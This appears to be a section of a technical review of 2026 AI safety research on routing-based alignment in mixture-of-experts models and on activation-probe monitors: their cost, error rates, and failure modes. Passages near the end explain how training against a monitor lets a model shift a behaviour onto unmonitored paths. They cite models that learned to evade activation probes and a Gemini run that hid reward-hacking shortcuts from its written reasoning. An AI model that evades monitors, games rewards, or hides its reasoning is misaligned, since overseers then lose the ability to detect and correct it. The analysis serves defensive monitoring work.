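Ordinary safety training of a mixture-of-experts model doesn't control whether the router or the experts change. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that if some experts already tend to produce refusals, training can take a shortcut. It can reduce harmful answers by sending jailbreaks to those experts, leaving the experts that produced the harmful answers largely unchanged.

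They tested this in OLMoE by recording which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak. They then forced the safety-trained models to use the same experts while reading it. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses. RASA is their own training method.

| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
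|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Much of the benefit of ordinary safety training disappeared when the old routing was restored, so it depended on the new routes. The models still did better than the original, which means that training had also repaired some of the experts. The comparison with RASA is uneven because RASA had changed the routing five to nine times less, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, so restoring the old routes disturbed it much less.

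RASA avoids the shortcut by training the experts and the router in alternate phases. Liang and colleagues pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that succeeds, and look for experts that run more often on the jailbreak. They train only those experts, about 10% to 15% in each layer, to refuse while the router stays fixed. They then freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreak more like the plain request. The second phase also limits a side effect of the first, in which more harmless requests end up going to the experts that have learned to refuse.

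Two further tests suggest that the repair trained the right experts. Resetting only those experts to their original weights reduced harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting random experts reduced them only to 92%. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%. These tests give much stronger evidence for a group of safety-relevant experts than the steering studies did, although the repair itself may have concentrated refusal in those experts.

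RASA is not a general solution to jailbreaks. After training on the persuasion attack alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave no harmless responses to FlipAttack. Training on all three attacks together protected the model completely against each of them, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that sound sensitive rose from 5% to 24%. About half of the attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation still succeeded.

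### When safety depends on the router

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, designed a system to rely on its routers for safety. They trained a set of small experts on harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and cybercrime, and added them to Mistral-7B. They then froze these experts and trained routers at each layer on 800 safe, informative answers. The system, called SafeMoE, gave safe responses to 90.8% of harmful requests on average, compared with 17.4% for the original model.

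The routers can't have stored the safe answers, because they only choose and weight two experts at each layer. The experts matter too. Routers trained on the same 800 answers produced safe responses only 9% to 24% of the time when the experts had been trained on general medicine, finance and similar subjects. When the experts had been trained only to refuse, nearly every response was safe but uninformative. Surprisingly, mixtures of harmful experts can give safe answers, but this seems to depend on choosing experts again for each token. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues had the routers choose once, at the end of the prompt, for the whole response, the answers became unsafe.

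They state that the harmful knowledge remains intact if someone bypasses the router. Bypassing it is difficult for a user who can only send prompts, and one automated attack succeeded on only 1% of the requests in a standard test. But anyone with the weights could skip the router or merge a harmful expert directly into the model. The router is therefore a single point of failure here, although a clear switch is also convenient for an overseer to monitor.

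Redundancy has the opposite effect, as with the refusals that survived changes to Frank's gate, but training can reduce it. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) compares two small models with the same architecture, one of which was trained to predict the next word at every layer. Removing selected attention heads lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4 points in that model and 2.1 in the other, though the test had only eight cases. The largest reported ratio, 23 to 1, comes from 50 pronoun questions on which removing the heads helped slightly on average, but by too little relative to the spread to distinguish from zero.

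The best place for a clear switch therefore depends on what happens when it fails. Breaking the switch releases harmful behaviour if a safeguard depends on it, but damaging a module that a dangerous capability depends on removes that capability. Leaving the module on by mistake exposes the capability, though refusals and other safeguards can still work. Deleting the module before release is safer still, because an attacker would have to retrain the model to restore the capability.

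A developer might therefore isolate dangerous knowledge in a removable module and keep refusal spread across the network, though it isn't yet clear how well the two would work together. Roland and colleagues trained their models only to predict text, and they list teaching such a model to follow instructions as an open problem. Instruction training could teach the main network some of what the modules were meant to isolate, so developers would have to repeat the removal tests afterward.

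## Would a monitor of internal routing hold up in use, and could a model learn to evade it?

By the end of 2026, several companies had tried activation probes at product scale. Google uses them in public versions of Gemini, Anthropic has run one on a month of customer traffic, and Reflection AI has measured how much one slows its model Beam. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with weapons or hacking. None is meant to detect a goal or a persona, and nobody has shown that any of them reads a switch. These trials are therefore better evidence about whether activation monitoring is practical than about routing itself.

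### Running a probe is cheap

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token, and a running average smooths the scores so that one odd token is unlikely to trigger an alarm. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, to decide whether to refuse.

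The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. When Anthropic tested the full system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The full system used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of safeguards.

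People recruited to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. Attackers found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage version without a probe. The new rate is lower, but one discovery is too little evidence to establish that the probe made the system safer.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) measured the delay users would notice. The software holds back each token of Beam's answer until the probe has scored it. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on one of the model's four processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, not counting the cost of the extra hardware.

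### Error rates depend on the kind of input

Google's probes had trouble with long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used only short prompts and conversations to train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with such requests hidden among computer code.

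A probe that averages its scores over a long prompt will almost certainly miss a short harmful request. If the request takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens, its scores get only one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. Using the highest score instead finds the request, but it also gives a harmless prompt of the same length 900,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Even if each token had only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 59% of such prompts would trigger the monitor.

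Kramár and colleagues addressed this by computing weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and using the highest. The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised in a narrative missed |
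|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Highest scores in the prompt | 82.1 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The window probe nearly solved the problem of length without any training on long prompts, but it still missed many attacks of other kinds. Flash missed about half as many of those but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. When Kramár and colleagues sent Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

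These results also depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set as though a false alarm on ordinary traffic were ten times as bad as a missed attack. A developer more worried about missed attacks would choose a lower threshold and interrupt more people.

Beam's probe shows how much a threshold's effect can vary. Alfano and colleagues divided long conversations into passages and set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8%, compared with 7.2%) and was trained on labels from the same automated judge that supplied the test labels.

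At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless deployed conversations. At a stricter threshold, it detected 92% of the harmful synthetic conversations but only 73% of the harmful deployed ones. A company that tested the probe only on synthetic data would have expected better detection and fewer false alarms than it got in deployment.

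The probe did well against attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from an automated attacker, and the share that succeeded without triggering the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, at least one successful attack still got past the probe. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would withstand an attacker who could learn from its decisions.

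### Why one reading can miss a later change

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, so a probe reading at the end of the prompt can come too early. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran probes at every token of the prompt and the reasoning in seven such models. They call the series of scores a probe trajectory and use it to predict whether the final answer will be harmful.

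The average scores for harmful and safe answers began to separate when the models finished reading the prompt and began reasoning about it. At that point, the score tended to drop if the answer was going to be safe. A monitor that read the score only at the end of the prompt would miss this drop.

Taking a single reading later doesn't solve the problem, because scores from single tokens are too unstable. They changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUC of 0.72. Using each internal feature's highest value across all tokens raised this to 0.925, and using its average value raised it to 0.913.

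The score can fall even when it uses each feature's highest value so far. Suppose the score is the highest value so far of a harm feature minus that of a refusal feature. If these are 3 and 0 at the end of the prompt, the score is 3. If the refusal feature then reaches 4 during the reasoning, the score falls to −1.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained classifiers on the shape of the trajectory, such as its trend and how much it fluctuates. This helped in every case where the ordinary probe's AUC was below 0.70. But neither method was reliable when the written reasoning was misleading, which is when an overseer would most want an internal monitor. In 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, but not both. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless cases, each method detected only about 40% of the harmful answers that followed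 harmless-looking reasoning.

Continuous monitoring can also detect harm late or miss it entirely. Alfano and colleagues tested 2,828 harmful conversations. Beam's probe first fired after the first harmful passage in 795 of them and never fired in 168.

### Should a flag block a request or trigger a review?

Harmful requests are rare, so most alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. The router-based detector that Yang and colleagues built for Qwen3-VL stops an average of 95.9% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5.5% of the rest. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, it would stop 959 of them and wrongly refuse about 55,000 harmless ones.

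The system correctly refuses 959 requests (1,000 × 0.959) and wrongly refuses 54,945 (999,000 × 0.055), so only 1.7% of its roughly 55,900 refusals are correct.

The flags are a good guide to which requests deserve a closer look, but few companies would use them to refuse requests, because 98% of those refusals would be wrong. Flagged requests make up 5.6% of the traffic and include 96% of the harmful requests, so a flagged request is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random.

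Suppose a slower second check confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. The system then refuses 911 harmful requests and 549 harmless ones, so 62% of its refusals are correct. It also misses 48 harmful requests that the probe had correctly flagged. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and a text classifier do make different mistakes. Their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

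The 55,900 flags would be too many for people to read, so another model would usually do the second check, and people would read only the cases it can't settle. The system could also respond to a flag by reminding the model about safety or pausing before the model uses a tool.

An immediate block makes more sense when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, or when harmful requests are common. If half of the requests from a suspicious group of accounts were harmful, about 95% of the same detector's refusals would be correct. Relying on review is also riskier when alarms come late. If an agent can delete files within seconds, an hour-long review can only establish what went wrong.

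### Three ways a monitor can fail

A monitor can fail because the inputs change, because later training moves the representation, or because training rewards a low monitor score. All three may look like the same drop in accuracy, but they need different responses.

Even when the model hasn't changed, its inputs may differ from those the probe was trained on, as Google's long prompts did. Frank's refusal gate also gave a weaker signal when the form of a request changed, and trait vectors can depend on the persona a model has adopted. The usual remedy is to collect examples of the new inputs, or to choose a better way of combining the scores, as Kramár and colleagues did.

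When later training moves the representation, the information often remains in another direction, as Duan found after ordinary fine-tuning that did not favour hiding the signal. A new probe can then recover it.

If training rewards a low monitor score, it directly favours any change that lowers the score, whether or not the behaviour changes. Suppose a behaviour can use two internal paths with strengths $r$ and $s$, and that the training task requires their sum to be 1. The monitor reads only $r$. Training minimises the cost of using the paths, plus a penalty of weight $k$ on what the monitor reads:

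$$\text{minimise } r^2 + s^2 + k\,r^2 \quad \text{subject to } r + s = 1$$

Substituting $s = 1 - r$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2(1+k)\,r - 2(1-r) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{1}{2+k}$$

Without a penalty, $k$ is 0 and each path has strength 0.5. With $k = 8$, $r$ falls to 0.1 and $s$ rises to 0.9. The behaviour is exactly as strong as before, because $r + s$ is still 1. An alarm that goes off when $r$ is above 0.3 would stop going off once $k$ passes about 1.3.

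This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training only has to find the way of doing the task that gives the lowest loss. But if the second path doesn't exist, then $s = 0$ and $r$ must be 1, so the signal cannot fall unless the behaviour does, however large the penalty is.

Two experiments described earlier resemble these cases. In *Routing Subspaces*, penalising internal directions only moved the installed behaviour to somewhat different directions, so a second path was available. Removing Nadaf's persona subspace during fine-tuning prevented the bad behaviour altogether, which suggests this training had no easy second path.

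More directly, models trained against activation monitors have learned to avoid detection by some of them, as Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, report.

### An accident with written reasoning

Google reported a related failure in October 2026, involving text rather than activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

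According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore have found about 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training, but only about 64% at the end.

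Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold at full scale.

This result comes from text, so it is only an analogy for routing. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning and still take a shortcut, but an internal state that the behaviour depends on could be much harder to replace. The need to check behaviour as well as the monitored signal does carry over. Google could tell that shortcuts had not declined because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If it had checked only the reasoning, the 61% fall would have looked like a success.

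### What safeguards can and cannot do

The most important safeguard is to keep the monitor out of the training objective, because the other safeguards become less reliable once a model is trained against the monitor. Omitting the monitor's score from the formula is not enough, since a developer who repeatedly trains new versions and keeps the one with the lowest probe score is also selecting for models that the monitor doesn't flag. Gupta and Jenner point out that a monitor can also become a training signal when developers retrain a model on problem cases the monitor found in use.

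Developers won't want to throw these cases away, because they are valuable. Gradient-routing experiments by Ward and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the monitor determines which neurons learn from an attempt but never changes the reward. Developers could also keep a second monitor for audits and never use its scores to choose data, rewards or versions of the model.

If training changes the representation a monitor relies on, the obvious response is to refit the monitor after each training run. This may not require many new responses from the updated model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on existing labelled examples inserted into a template, and others on the models' own reasoning and answers. On a 100-point AUC scale, the template-trained probes scored within three points of the others in five models, but about 10 and 12 points worse in the two Gemma 4 models. A developer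 would therefore have to check the template method on each new model.

Refitting the probe still requires correctly labelled examples. People can label a request for malware, but they may not know which of a model's wrong answers were deliberate. If a behaviour has become hard to recognise in the text, people may label examples of it as harmless, and the new probe would then learn the same mistake. Model organisms can supply reliable labels, but only for behaviour that researchers trained into them.

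A signal is harder to hide from a monitor that reads several layers. When the probe of Cunningham and colleagues read every layer, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded, and more succeeded when it read fewer. Beam's probe works well with only one layer, so reading many layers isn't always necessary. Both results concern users, who can change their prompts but can't reshape the model's representations.

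In the two-path example, a monitor that added $r$ and $s$ would always read 1, so moving strength from one path to the other would not evade it. But a real probe learns its weights from examples, so it may give no weight to a path that the model wasn't using when the probe was trained. Monitoring more layers helps only if the monitor has learned to detect the relevant signals in them.

Developers can look for other paths with the test of dependence, in which they remove the signal and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, as nearly all of Gemma's choices did without Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, a low reading of the signal is poor evidence of safety. The test can find only paths that already exist, though, and later training may build new ones, so developers would have to repeat it after each major training run, much as they would refit the probe.

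A text monitor is also worth keeping even if the probe seems better, because it doesn't depend on the same internal directions. Cunningham and colleagues got their strongest results by combining the two. Both can fail together, particularly if training penalises the model based on both, but if they increasingly disagree, an overseer would have a reason to investigate.

### The case for training on a probe

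A probe's score could still be useful in training despite these risks. A reward based only on answers can teach a model to give answers that look good to the judge. A probe might detect that the model is relying on a shortcut or has recognised a request as harmful, even when the answer doesn't reveal it. It can also score every token, and it costs far less than having people or another large model evaluate each attempt.

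Whether such a penalty helps depends on how easily the model can do without the behaviour. In the earlier example, the task required the behaviour at full strength. Suppose the task only favours it, so that training minimises

$$(1-r-s)^2 + r^2 + s^2 + k\,r^2$$

Without a penalty, both paths have a strength of 1/3, and the behaviour has a strength of about 0.67. With a penalty of $k = 8$, the monitored path's strength $r$ falls to 0.05 and the second path's strength $s$ rises to 0.47. The monitor's reading falls by 84%, but the behaviour falls by only 21%. If there is no second path, the same penalty lowers both the reading and the behaviour from 0.5 to 0.1. Training on a probe can therefore reduce the behaviour a lot, somewhat or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the probe's score alone.

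There is little evidence that such a monitor would hold up in use. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but they leave open whether this would be useful and whether a probe would remain reliable if a model tried to evade it. The closest successes used other internal signals. For example, Liang and colleagues trained a router to treat jailbreaks more like plain harmful requests, but only after training the responsible experts to refuse. They judged the result by the model's responses.

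That experiment suggests conditions for trying the same with a probe. The developer should start with a behaviour that people can count without the probe, and train the computation that produces it. If the probe's score then falls much faster than the behaviour, the developer should stop, because the training is probably making the probe worse at detecting the behaviour.
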